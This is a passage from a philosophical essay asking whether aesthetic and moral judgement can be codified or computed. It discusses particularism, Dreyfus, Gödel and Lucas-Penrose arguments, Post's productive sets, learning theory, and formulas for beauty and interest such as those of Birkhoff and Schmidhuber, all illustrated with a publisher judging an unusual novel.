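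Particularists also argue from the way reasons change with context. The fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to (at a funeral, say), or no reason at all. This resembles Sibley's point about the shade that helps one painting and ruins another. Generalists reply that these changes may themselves follow rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a vase were delicate exactly when it was either pale and thin or dark and thick. Paleness would then make thin vases delicate and prevent thick ones from being delicate, so it wouldn't count for or against delicacy in general, but a one-sentence rule would still cover every case.

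So nobody has proved that rules can't capture taste or morality, though the failure of every attempt to write rules for "graceful" is some evidence that they can't. Even Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, finds a use for principles. In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Benedict Smith (2006) reports Dancy's view that a principle can emerge from particular cases and serve as a "reminder" of the importance a property can have. The publisher's new criterion would do less harm if the staff treated it as a reminder that inventories can matter, because they would still be free to reject a dull one.

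### From no rules to no computation

Anyone who wants to use this tradition against machines has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Taste is not codifiable. No finite set of principles that a person could understand and apply gives the right verdicts.
2. Whatever is not codifiable is not computable.
3. So taste is not computable.

Kant, Sibley and McDowell give reasons to believe that taste can't be codified. The inference that what can't be codified can't be computed is much weaker, because ordinary technology provides counterexamples.

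Take a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. It receives an image of 28 by 28 dots, which is 784 numbers. It combines these in 100 intermediate units and then combines the results into ten scores, one for each digit. The network contains

$$784 \times 100 + 100 + 100 \times 10 + 10 = 79{,}510$$

adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by the method described earlier. On the standard test images, a network of this size gets about 97 or 98 in every hundred right. The network certainly computes its answers, but a clerk who did the arithmetic by hand couldn't learn from it what makes a mark a 3. One of the numbers might be 0.37, and it would mean only that a certain dot adds a little to the total for a certain unit. Nobody could use the 79,510 numbers as reasons, or apply them by eye to the next envelope.

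A defender of the argument might object that the numbers *are* a finite set of exact instructions, so reading digits is codifiable. In that broad sense, what isn't codifiable is trivially not computable, because every program is a finite set of instructions. But then the claim that taste isn't codifiable loses its support, because the rules of Kant's critics, Sibley's descriptions of vases and McDowell's principles were all things a person could grasp and follow. Showing that taste is uncodifiable in the broad sense would require showing that no program gives the right verdicts, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The argument looks convincing only if "codifiable" refers to rules a person could follow in the claim about taste, and to any program in the claim about computation.

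Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems, such as telling whether any given program will eventually stop. They have never shown this by observing that people can't say how they do something.

The argument still fails if, as Sibley says in his remark about complexity, even unlimited descriptive precision wouldn't yield conditions for "graceful". A digital photograph of a painting is a list of numbers that give the colour of each dot. It is a very full description in non-aesthetic terms, and Sibley is right that reading it aloud wouldn't force anyone to admit that the painting is graceful. But when a screen turns the same list into a picture, a person with taste can see that it is. The list therefore held enough information for her eyes and brain to reach that judgement. Sibley gives reasons to think that they didn't reach it by checking conditions, but no reason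 to think that nothing could compute it.

Particularists accept a point of this kind in their own debate. Few philosophers believe that two acts could be exactly alike in every natural respect while one was right and the other wrong. If the majority is right, some true generalisation links every complete natural description to a moral verdict. Both sides agree that this huge list isn't a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Those are good reasons not to call it a principle, but they wouldn't stop a program from using it, because a program doesn't have to explain anything.

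Dancy, the best-known opponent of moral principles, has suggested that neural networks could help us understand how people classify situations without principles. So a particularist need not hold that moral judgement is beyond computation. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained simple networks to classify moral cases, and used them to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion. His discussion focuses on whether a standard is *surveyable*, meaning limited in length and complexity, and he treats surveyable standards as attempts to describe how cases resemble one another. A network could therefore work without stated principles, even if a person studying it found rough principles in how it sorts the cases. The digit reader shows that a task can be computable without being codifiable, but it doesn't show that taste is uncodifiable.

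Sibley imagines a man without taste who tries to hide the fact by calculating his aesthetic judgements. By careful observation the man works out some generalisations about what people call delicate, and he often says the right thing. Sibley thinks he would be unreliable, because a slight change in an object might ruin his calculations at any time. How well this prediction holds depends on how much the man has observed and how many generalisations he can manage. A large network can manage far more, though it may have a similar weakness. Since 2013 researchers have repeatedly made image classifiers give absurd answers by changing pictures too slightly for people to notice.

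Sibley also suggests a good test that someone could try on a program. If we told the man that some clumsy object was delicate and invented an explanation, he wouldn't detect the deception.

But Sibley would deny that the man has taste, however often he is right, because he "has not seen, but guessed" that the object is delicate. This is a claim about having taste and, like Searle's locked room, it leaves open whether a machine could match the verdicts of people who have it.

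### What a learner must have picked up

The Australian philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that value terms must have a pattern, because people manage to learn them. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, starts from the way descriptive information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we change them back. As Tsu presents it, their main argument runs:

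1. People learn a term such as "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. Afterwards they can apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common and the learners have latched onto it, even if it is enormously complex and they can't state it.
4. So the term is not shapeless.

The common feature may be an odd one. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature and only overlap in various ways, as members of a family do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that if some games are alike in having a winner, others in using a ball and others in passing the time, then they all share the feature of doing at least one of these things.

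If their argument works, it supports the idea that a program could learn to judge novels, because whatever the editor learned from the books she has read would be a pattern that something else could learn too. Tsu collects four replies. One, from Jay Garfield, is that creatures with limited minds can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and nobody has produced such a pattern for "game". This reply now looks weak, because the digit reader learned from examples a pattern that nobody can state briefly, and people may do the same.

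Dancy appeals instead to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like, rather than a feature that all birds share. John Horty's work suggests that they learn defaults. We infer that Tweety flies when we are told that Tweety is a bird, and withdraw the inference when we hear that Tweety is a penguin. Both accounts may describe human concepts better than a hidden common feature does. But sufficient similarity to a typical bird is itself a pattern, in the broad sense that Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow, and a program can measure similarity or apply a default and withdraw it, so neither reply excludes computation.

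McDowell's reply is more troublesome. Perhaps the only thing that right acts, or good novels, have in common is that people with a certain sensibility respond to them in the same way. If so, the learner has acquired that sensibility, by coming to share the interests and sense of humour of those who have it, and hasn't found a pattern in the novels. Tsu points out that McDowell says only that there *need* be no pattern in the things themselves, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that there must be one.

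They object that people would then be responding consistently to what is really a mess. Tsu answers with the example of jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions, so a word can be used consistently without picking out a unified kind. A geologist's instrument could still identify jade by testing for one mineral and then the other. Tsu accepts that jade has a pattern in this sense, but he considers it too trivial to interest anyone looking for moral principles.

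If McDowell is right, a machine that analysed only the text of novels might find no usable pattern. It would also need information about the people who respond to the novels. This changes what a program has to compute, but it doesn't show that a program can't compute it. A foreigner who lives in a Chinese village for ten years learns about filial piety from what the villagers do and say, and a machine could be given some of the same information.

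A later paper, *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020), gives another reason to think that a finite set of rules will fail. Yellow shoelaces normally have no moral importance, but they acquire some if you promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date. Almost anything could matter in the right context, so the list of features that might matter has no end. This is a problem for anyone trying to write the list, but it doesn't rule out a finite program, since the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and cover infinitely many pairs of numbers.

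### Dreyfus on rules and on neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus distinguished acting without rules from being beyond computation. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he remarked that the planets aren't solving equations as they go round the sun, although physicists use equations to calculate their orbits. Similarly, a computer might simulate the physics of a person's brain even if she followed no rules. Dreyfus thought such a simulation hopelessly impractical. He was criticising the research that dominated artificial intelligence at the time, which tried to write down the facts and rules that people supposedly used.

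One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on horses. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, past results and jockey. But the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but then the program would need another rule for when to consider allergies, and a further rule for when to apply that one. People avoid this regress, he argued, because they are already involved in a situation and some things in it strike them as important. Like Polanyi, he thought that anyone who tried to spell all of this out would leave out what made it work.

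Dreyfus's argument explained well why hand-written systems kept failing outside narrow domains, but it was a less reliable guide to what machines could achieve by other means. He had pointed to the weak chess programs of his day as evidence that the method was stalling. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by examining huge numbers of positions, without a grandmaster's sense of which few moves deserve attention.

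Neural networks called for a different argument, because nobody has to write down their rules. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave one in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They welcomed networks as a way to produce skilled behaviour without a theory of the skill. But a network is useful only if it generalises, which means giving the right answer to new inputs of the same type as those it learned from. The brothers asked what makes two inputs the same type.

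They tell a story about an army project that trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks in it from photographs without them. The network did well, even on photographs it hadn't been trained on, but failed on a new batch. All the original photographs with tanks had been taken on one day and all those without on another, and the network had learned to recognise the difference in the light. Nobody seems to have traced the project, so the story may not be true, but the mistake it describes is common. The designers would say that the network failed to generalise, but it would be just as accurate to say that it generalised perfectly by a different definition of "same type", which happened to agree with theirs on every earlier photograph.

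Which definition a network ends up with depends partly on its examples and partly on what its designers build in: how they turn inputs into numbers, how they connect the units, and how they adjust them. Computer scientists call such built-in preferences the learner's *bias*, and no learner can do without one. Suppose that a learner sees only five yes-or-no features of each manuscript. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations, and a rule says "accept" or "reject" for each, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. After the learner has seen correct verdicts on 20 of the combinations,

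$$2^{32-20} = 2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

rules still fit everything it has seen. For any combination it hasn't seen, exactly 2,048 of these say "accept" and 2,048 say "reject". Without some reason to prefer certain rules, such as their simplicity, the learner has gained no guidance about the unseen cases.

This also weakens Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from learning. A person who learned "right" from finitely many examples must have picked up some pattern, but the same examples fit countless other patterns. People mostly agree about the next case because they start with similar biases. The Dreyfus brothers thought that a network would need human needs, desires and emotions, and a body like ours, to generalise reliably as we do. That requirement may be too strong, because a network that learns from an enormous amount of human writing and from people's ratings of its answers can pick up many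 human preferences indirectly. Engineers can also correct the network when it diverges, but only if they know which answers count as divergent.

### Two rules that fit every past case

With an established standard, they do know. If the digit reader mistakes a 7 for a 1, people can supply the right answer and continue training. A new standard removes this safeguard, as a small example shows. Suppose that a publisher's earlier verdicts looked like this:

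| Manuscript | Has a continuous plot | Early details gain meaning later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Family saga | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Sea adventure | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Travel diary | No | No | Reject |
| Office memoir | No | No | Reject |
| Inventory novel | No | Yes | Not yet decided |

The inventory novel has no plot, but a cradle in its first list is missing from the second and returns near the end with different initials carved on it. One learner concluded from the earlier verdicts that the house accepts books with plots. Another concluded that it accepts books whose early details gain meaning later. Both conclusions fit all five past verdicts, but the first learner will reject the new manuscript and the second will accept it.

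The record of past verdicts can't settle which of the learners has learned the right rule. A preference for simplicity might favour plots, which are easier to detect, and a different way of representing the texts might favour details. The editor is in the same position. She has read the same books as her colleagues, so if she judges new work differently, it is because she brings something different to what she has read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism mentions a similar suggestion, that moral wisdom may be a skill that serves people well over a wide range of cases but can still fail in utterly new ones.

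If her colleagues come to agree with her, they may say that they had always cared about details, and had valued plots only because plots make details matter. The book would then be a new instance of an old value. Or they may say that the book changed what they cared about. The two rules agreed on every earlier book, so the colleagues' earlier verdicts fit either account.

Training on past verdicts works even less well when a new standard contradicts them. Suppose readers come to value inventories for their own sake, and decide that the house was wrong to reject the travel diary, which consisted largely of packing lists. If a learner had started out with this preference, it would have accepted the diary, and the training program would have treated that as an error and adjusted the learner's numbers to correct it. Training it on ten thousand more of the house's old decisions would have removed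 the preference more thoroughly.

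## Arguments from mathematical logic

A learner that started with a preference for meaningful details would have accepted the inventory novel, while another trained on the same verdicts would have rejected it. So the failure of one program doesn't show that every program would fail. Logicians have proofs that cover all programs, but those proofs are about whole numbers. Several writers have suggested that beauty is beyond computers for a similar reason.

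### Deciding and listing

A set of whole numbers is *decidable* if some program can work out, in a finite number of steps, whether any given whole number belongs to it. The set of even numbers is decidable, because the program only has to look at the last digit. A set is *recursively enumerable*, or *listable* for short, if some program prints all its members and nothing else. The program may run for ever and print the members in any order, but it must eventually print each one.

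Every decidable set is listable, since a program can test 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the numbers that pass. But some listable sets aren't decidable. Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, discusses David Hilbert's 1900 problem of finding a method to tell whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers. A program can try every equation with every combination of numbers, in an order that leaves none out, and print an equation when it finds a solution. It will eventually print $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$, because $x = 3$ and $y = 2$ work. It will never print $x^2 = 4y + 2$, because a square number never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, but nobody could learn this just by watching the output. Post wrote that Hilbert's problem "begs for an unsolvability proof". Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970, so no program can tell,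 for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

If one program lists the numbers in a set and a second lists all the other numbers, we can always find out whether a number belongs to the set. To check 57, we run the two programs by turns until one of them prints 57. Post proves that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement, the numbers outside it, are listable.

### A set that no program can list

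A set $S$ is *productive* if a computable procedure can take any program that lists only members of $S$ and return a member that the program misses. Post worked mainly with the complements of such sets, and called a complement *creative* when it is listable.

For the standard example, we number all the listing programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $S$ contain every number whose program does not list that number. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbering began like this:

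| Program | What it lists | Does it list its own number? | Is its number in $S$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even numbers | No | Yes |
| 2 | Prime numbers | Yes | No |
| 3 | Nothing | No | Yes |
| 4 | Square numbers | Yes | No |
| 5 | Only 1 and 3 | No | Yes |

Program 5 lists only members of $S$, and it misses 5. Every program that lists only members of $S$ misses its own number in the same way:

1. Let program $k$ list only members of $S$.
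2. Suppose it lists $k$. Then $k$ is in $S$, which means that program $k$ does not list $k$. That is a contradiction.
3. So program $k$ does not list $k$.
4. So $k$ is in $S$, by the definition of $S$, and program $k$ has missed it.

The procedure that finds a missing member therefore just returns the program's own number. We can repair program 5 by writing another program that lists 1, 3 and 5, but the new program has its own number, perhaps 912, which it doesn't list. A single program could even make infinitely many such repairs, but it would still miss its own number.

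A formal system of mathematics is in effect a program that lists theorems. If every statement it proves about which programs fail to list which numbers is true, it must miss some true statements of this kind, and we can find one and add it to the system. Post concluded from results like this that even in this small area "mathematical thinking is, and must remain, essentially creative".

A set can be unlistable without being productive. By Cantor's argument, there are far more sets of whole numbers than programs, so nearly all sets are unlistable. Post also built what he called a *simple* set. Its complement is infinite but contains no infinite listable set, so any program that lists only members of the complement can list only finitely many. No computable procedure could keep supplying new members, because running it repeatedly would list infinitely many.

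### Beauty as a prospective attribute

In *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic: Three Classes of Ideas* (1952), the logician John Myhill used these distinctions to classify ideas outside mathematics. The cosmologist John D. Barrow, in a passage reproduced in the quotation collection *John D. Barrow*, explains that Myhill called an attribute *prospective* if it is neither decidable nor listable. Barrow gives beauty, ugliness, truth, harmony, simplicity and poetry as examples, and writes that no finite set of rules can encompass their novelty.

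Whether a manuscript has more than 500 pages is decidable. Whether a mathematical conjecture has a proof from given axioms is listable but not, in general, decidable. A search can find a proof if there is one, but it can't establish that there is none. On Barrow's account, whether a manuscript is beautiful would be neither decidable nor listable. The biologist Olaf Wolkenhauer begins his essay *The Beauty of Mathematics* (2009) with a slogan attributed to Myhill, "No non-poetic account of reality can be complete."

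Myhill warned that if a problem is unsolvable, we can't infer that "yes" and "no" are both wrong answers. Even if no program could tell which manuscripts are good, every manuscript might still be definitely good or definitely not. These theorems therefore don't support the view that value is subjective.

Vaclav Benes responded in 1953 with *On some alleged philosophical implications of mathematical logic*, and Myhill replied the next year with *Retort to Mr. Benes*. Whether the theorems have any implications for beauty depends on how closely beautiful things resemble the members of $S$.

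### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a number's membership in $S$, a book's quality is a matter of degree and may depend on which other books exist. Even if each manuscript had one right verdict, the good manuscripts up to any fixed length would form a decidable set, because a gigantic but finite table could contain every verdict. The theorems can therefore apply only if we count books of unlimited length, whereas the editor's practical difficulty arises with books of 300 pages.

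We also defined $S$ in one sentence before considering any particular program. When program 5 misses the number 5, anyone who understands that original definition can use it to explain why 5 belongs. With a productive set, people have fully described what they are looking for but still can't list all of it. The editor had the opposite problem, because she had a manuscript but no definition to apply to it.

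A realist about value could repair the comparison by taking $S$ to contain all the good books, with goodness fixed for all time, and each program to represent the standards people accept at some date. A book the program misses would then be good in a way those standards leave out. But if people partly create new standards, as the Crow had to when they reworked their idea of courage, there is no fixed set of good books for any program to miss.

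Even a realist has no proof that the good books are productive, which would require a procedure that takes any program listing only good books and returns another good book. Artists may do something similar when they study what others are writing and try to write what is missing. But a book isn't good just because it differs from all the others, whereas the number that program 5 misses is guaranteed to be in $S$. The definition of a productive set also requires the procedure to be computable, so anyone who proved that the good books form such a set would have described a machine that produces new good books on demand. It would be odd to use that proof to argue that machines can't recognise good books.

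Good books might instead resemble the complement of Post's simple set. Then any program that printed only good books would eventually stop producing new ones. This would be a real limit, though the program might take longer than human history to reach it. Nobody has given evidence that good books are like this. Barrow (1991) is unsure whether such cases exist. He observes that people find nothing mathematical about music or art, but allows that we may not have found the right idealisations, and asks whether we can be sure that anything resists mathematics for a deeper reason.

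The theorems also rule out only perfect performance. A program that prints every possible text will print every good book along with the rubbish, and a program that prints *Middlemarch* and stops will make no mistakes. If a set is unlistable, no program can print every member and nothing else, but people don't do that either. Case points out in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that nobody claims people can list all the truths of arithmetic, and no editor has listed all the good novels. Since every human would also fail this test, a machine's failure can't show that humans have something extra.

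A program can eventually give the right answer about whether any number is in $S$ if it is allowed to revise its answers. For each number $n$, it first answers "yes, $n$ is in $S$", and then runs program $n$. If program $n$ ever prints $n$, it changes the answer to "no". It revises each answer at most once, but it can't always report that an answer is final, just as critics who revise their opinions of a book don't know whether they will revise them again.

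Hofstadter's *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982) makes a similar argument about typefaces. It responds to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written about designing letters by adjusting many parameters. Hofstadter argued, by comparison with mathematical logic, that no set of parameters could capture the essence of a category such as the letter A. This is a plausible warning to designers, who can probably always draw a readable A that a given set of controls can't produce. But it isn't a proof about all programs, because a fixed grid of black and white dots allows only finitely many pictures, and a gigantic table could pick out the readable ones here too. Hofstadter didn't conclude that computers must fail with style. One of his research projects, Letter Spirit, aimed at a program that would see a few letters of an alphabet and design the rest in the same style.

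### Lucas and Penrose on mathematical insight

Even if logic can't show that recognising value is beyond programs, it might show that some other human ability is, and it would then be reasonable to suspect that taste is too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians have such an ability, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

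They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take a formal system $F$ that can express basic arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence $G_F$ that is true exactly when $F$ doesn't prove it. If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it doesn't prove $G_F$, and so $G_F$ is true. The argument about mathematicians then runs:

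1. Suppose that some system $F$ proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician could come to know.
2. $F$ is consistent, because what she knows can't contradict itself.
3. So $G_F$ is true, and $F$ doesn't prove it.
4. She can follow Gödel's reasoning, so she can know that $G_F$ is true.
5. So she can know something that $F$ doesn't prove, which contradicts the first premise.
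6. So no such system captures what she can know, and she isn't a machine.

The standard reply is that the fourth step doesn't follow. Gödel's reasoning shows her that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true, and the usual systems can prove that conditional too. To conclude $G_F$, she has to know that $F$ is consistent, but the second premise is only that $F$ is consistent, not that she knows it. Case makes the same distinction. A system that captured everything she could ever know about arithmetic might be billions of lines long. If she were shown it, she might not recognise it as a description of herself, let alone see that it contained no contradiction. Mathematicians can be badly wrong about consistency. In 1902, Gottlob Frege learned that Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in the system on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic.

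The numbered programs illustrate the same gap. The procedure that returns a program's own number gives 2 for program 2, but 2 isn't in $S$, because program 2 lists the primes and 2 is a prime. The procedure returns a number for every program, but that number is sure to belong to $S$ only if the program lists nothing but members of $S$, and Post notes that there is no general method for telling whether a program does that.

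Penrose thought it unreasonable to deny that mathematicians know their methods are sound, since nobody could accept a proof while seriously doubting that proofs lead to truths. That seems right about the methods as mathematicians understand them, but a mathematician can trust her methods without knowing which program, if any, they amount to. Penrose's argument therefore doesn't rule out that she is a consistent program and can't prove which one. Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve.

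### Going beyond a list by algorithm

Case's main reply is that the method for getting from $F$ to $G_F$ is an algorithm, and this reply would work even if the mathematician did know that the system was consistent. Case therefore paraphrases arguments like Lucas's as "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine." Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, adds that a machine can also take the trivial step of making the new sentence an axiom. So a program can go beyond any system we give it, just as the mathematician does.

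Lucas could answer that this program must have a Gödel sentence of its own, which the mathematician can prove but the program can't. However, she can know that the sentence is true only if she knows that the program is consistent, the same assumption that caused trouble before. And if she is computable, the theorem applies to her too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but few people would conclude that they have a kind of insight he lacks.

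Post and Case agree about the mathematics but describe it differently. For Post, creativity lies in the fact that any mechanical process can be transcended. Case replies that in Post's examples one algorithm transcends another. Each step is algorithmic, as Case says, but Post is right that no program fixed in advance contains all the steps. There is no general method for checking that the list one starts from is free of errors, and this check is closer to the editor's problem than the step beyond the list is. Anyone can mechanically produce a manuscript that fails her publishing house's scoring sheet, for example by deleting the plot from one that scores well. She has to judge whether the result is any good, and she can't infer that from its failing the sheet.

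Case also considers the unexpected images that sometimes lead people to solve difficult problems or make works of great beauty. He suggests that these images seem non-algorithmic only because people are mostly unaware of the brain processes that produce them. This explains why creativity might feel free of rules even if it isn't, much as the chick sexers felt they had nothing to go on. It doesn't show that the brain processes are computable. Case bases that claim on a working hypothesis that the universe is discrete and its expected behaviour, if not its exact behaviour, is computable.

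Myhill once held a view that fits Case's better than Lucas's. Case quotes him as writing in 1952 that the theorems of Gödel and Alonzo Church, who had proved certain problems unsolvable, are "psychological laws". On that view, the theorems describe limits on human minds, so they can't be evidence that minds escape those limits. But when Case discussed this with him many years later, Myhill no longer favoured the idea that people are essentially algorithmic.

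### Limits that people may share

The proof about $S$ concerns programs that run without further input. An editor keeps reading new manuscripts, and a machine could too, so a theorem about learners fits them better. Case describes one that Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1974 and Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975.

A learner receives a sequence of whole numbers, one at a time, and after each number it guesses a program that would generate the whole sequence. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on a correct program. With all programs numbered, one learner always guesses the program whose number is the first term. It succeeds on every sequence whose first term is the number of a program that generates it. Another learner always guesses that all remaining terms will be zero, and it succeeds on every sequence that is zero from some point on.

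No single computable learner can learn every sequence that either of these simple learners can. Suppose a learner succeeds on every sequence that ends in zeros. We can build a sequence it fails on by supplying zeros until its latest guess predicts another zero, then supplying a 1, and repeating this for ever. The learner must eventually predict a zero each time, or it would fail on a sequence that did end in zeros. So it keeps making wrong guesses and never settles on a correct program. A standard technique allows a program to use its own number, so we can make the first term the number of a program that generates the sequence. The first simple learner then finds a correct program as soon as it sees that term.

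Case takes the theorem to suggest that science needs people with different cognitive styles. If people are computable, the theorem applies to them, and for every editor there is some pattern that she can't learn but somebody else can. The defeating sequence is artificial, since we built it to defeat one particular learner, and nobody has shown that real books contain anything similar. Case thinks natural examples tend to follow artificial ones. Gödel's original sentence was artificial, for example, and mathematicians later found much more natural statements that a standard system of arithmetic can't prove.

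Case also describes a theorem about learners that must never propose a rule that contradicts what they have already seen. These learners succeed on strictly fewer kinds of sequence than learners that may contradict the evidence for a time. One example is the set of sequences that contain only finitely many different numbers, the largest of which is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A learner can learn all of these by always guessing the program named by the largest number so far. Some of its early guesses may contradict terms it has already seen, but it will be right once the largest number has appeared. No learner that avoids such contradictions can learn all of these sequences. A publisher that refused to consider any new standard unless it fitted every past verdict would be imposing a similar restriction. The comparison is only partial, because the rule that finally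 succeeds in the theorem fits every term, whereas a new standard may require the publisher to admit that it was wrong about the travel diary.

A publisher could respond to the theorem about the two simple learners by employing both. On any sequence that either can learn, one of them would eventually be making the right guess. But the publisher would still have to choose between them, and no computable method could always settle on the right one. Such a method, combined with the two learners, would form a single learner that could learn every sequence that either of them can, which the theorem rules out.

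## Formal measures of interest and novelty

A publisher needs a method that does well on real manuscripts, even if it doesn't always settle on the right rule. Since the 1930s people have proposed formulas for beauty, interest and novelty that might help. Two cases show what each formula measures. A page of random letters is unlike anything in print but has no value, so a formula that gives it a high score isn't measuring value. The inventory novel broke the rules of its form when it reached the editor, and later became a model for other books. A formula that could recognise value as well as she did would have given it a high score before anyone changed the rules.

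### Order and complexity

In 1933 the mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed that the aesthetic measure $M$ of a thing is

$$M = \frac{O}{C},$$

where $O$ is its order and $C$ its complexity. Roughly, symmetry and repetition add to a design's order, and the number and variety of its parts add to its complexity. Random letters have a lot of complexity and hardly any order, so they score close to zero, as they should.

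Later experimenters got contradictory results when they tested Birkhoff's ratio, according to *Echoes of the Land* (2025). The psychologist Hans Eysenck concluded from his own experiments that people like complexity, and *On the mathematics of beauty* (2017) gives his alternative as $M = O \times C$. Suppose a floor tile has order 6 and complexity 4, and a carpet has order and complexity of 12. Birkhoff's formula gives the tile 1.5 and the carpet 1, but Eysenck's gives the tile 24 and the carpet 144. Eysenck's formula is also more prone to overrating noise. If a page of random letters had order 0.1 and complexity 10,000, it would score 1,000, far more than the carpet.

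Somebody has to decide what counts as order before either formula can be used. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023) applies Birkhoff's ratio to written music. It measures order by combining symmetry with harmony, which it calculates mainly from music theory. A composer who abandons accepted harmony, as Arnold Schoenberg did, therefore scores lower for order, however carefully he organises his notes. A publisher that counted a continuous plot as order would similarly give the inventory novel a low score. It could add inventories to the formula once critics had explained them, but by then it would be too late to help the editor.

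### Learning to compress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber doesn't think there is an ideal balance of order and complexity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that a thing is interesting for as long as an observer is learning to describe it more briefly. The observer, which can be a person or a machine, stores everything it perceives and looks for patterns that let it store the same record in fewer bits. Schmidhuber calls data $D$ more beautiful to observer $O$ the fewer bits $O$ needs to encode it at time $t$. If $B$ is this subjective beauty, interestingness $I$ is the rate at which it grows:

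$$I(D, O(t)) \propto \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}.$$

To apply this, we compare the length of the observer's old code for a record $h$ with the length of its new code for the same record. The reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the observer's methods of compression before and after learning, and $C$ is the number of bits each one needs.

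Suppose the inventory novel contains 40 lists of 16 objects, and each object is one of 1,024 things that a household might own. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, it takes 10 bits to name an object. A reader who sees no pattern needs $40 \times 16 \times 10 = 6{,}400$ bits to record the lists. Then she notices that each list after the first repeats the one before it with a single object replaced. She still needs 160 bits for the first list. For each of the other 39, she needs only 4 bits to say which of the 16 places changed and 10 bits to name the new object, so those lists take 546 bits together. If it takes another 94 bits to state the pattern, her total is 800 bits.

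| What she reads | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of objects chosen at random | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0 |
| One list printed 40 times, which she notices at once | About 170 | About 170 | 0 |
| The novel, on first reading | 6,400 | 800 | 5,600 |
| The novel, once she knows the pattern | 800 | 800 | 0 |

Interestingness is a rate, so it also depends on how quickly someone finds the pattern. If she takes four hours, she saves 1,400 bits an hour, while someone who takes 40 hours saves only 140.

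Schmidhuber's formula gives no reward for noise or total monotony, because neither leaves anything to learn. His first version, from 1990, rewarded a program for making wrong predictions, on the assumption that it would learn from them, so a program could have collected rewards forever by watching white noise. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in the predictions instead.

The formula gives the inventory novel a high score only for a reader who finds the pattern. If the editor's colleagues never notice it, they save nothing, so the lists score the same for them as random ones. Schmidhuber explains the limited popularity of Schoenberg's twelve-tone music the same way. Its structure is harder to hear, and people who have learned about it tend to appreciate the music more. So a low score doesn't show that there is no pattern to find. The digits of $\pi$, for example, look random to any simple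 statistical test, but a short program can print them all.

No general method finds the shortest program for a given set of data, so nobody can calculate how far a text could be compressed in principle. Schmidhuber avoids this by using whatever compression method the observer has at the time, so the score depends on the reader as well as the text.

Schmidhuber's account also explains how the editor could have wanted to read the manuscript again without knowing why. He says that someone looking at a work of art may feel the progress as pleasure without being able to say which of her memories became easier to compress. If this happened to the editor, she was responding to a real pattern she hadn't put into words, and a computer could have measured her progress.

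### Whether learnability is value

Forty pages of warehouse stock codes could follow the same pattern as the lists, with one code changed on each page. A reader who noticed the pattern would save the same 5,600 bits, but nobody would publish the codes as literature.

Schmidhuber could answer that the record includes everything the observer has ever perceived. A good novel may help her make sense of her family and neighbours, and so compress far more than its own text, whereas the stock codes help her compress nothing but themselves. This reply is reasonable, though nobody can carry out the calculation for a human reader. Even if someone could, the formula would measure insight, which isn't the only thing that makes a work good. For example, a manual on how to cheat pensioners may reveal real patterns in how people come to trust strangers.

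Schmidhuber excludes from his account the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, and of a song that someone associates with a first kiss, because these come from rewards other than learning. He also distinguishes interest from beauty. Something easy to describe can remain beautiful after it has become boring, which might explain why people return to books they know well. But if beauty is ease of description, a face is more beautiful the more it resembles faces one already knows, and a strange manuscript starts at a disadvantage. Neither measure covers a wrong like the one Carmita Wood suffered, which was wrong regardless of what anyone learned from it.

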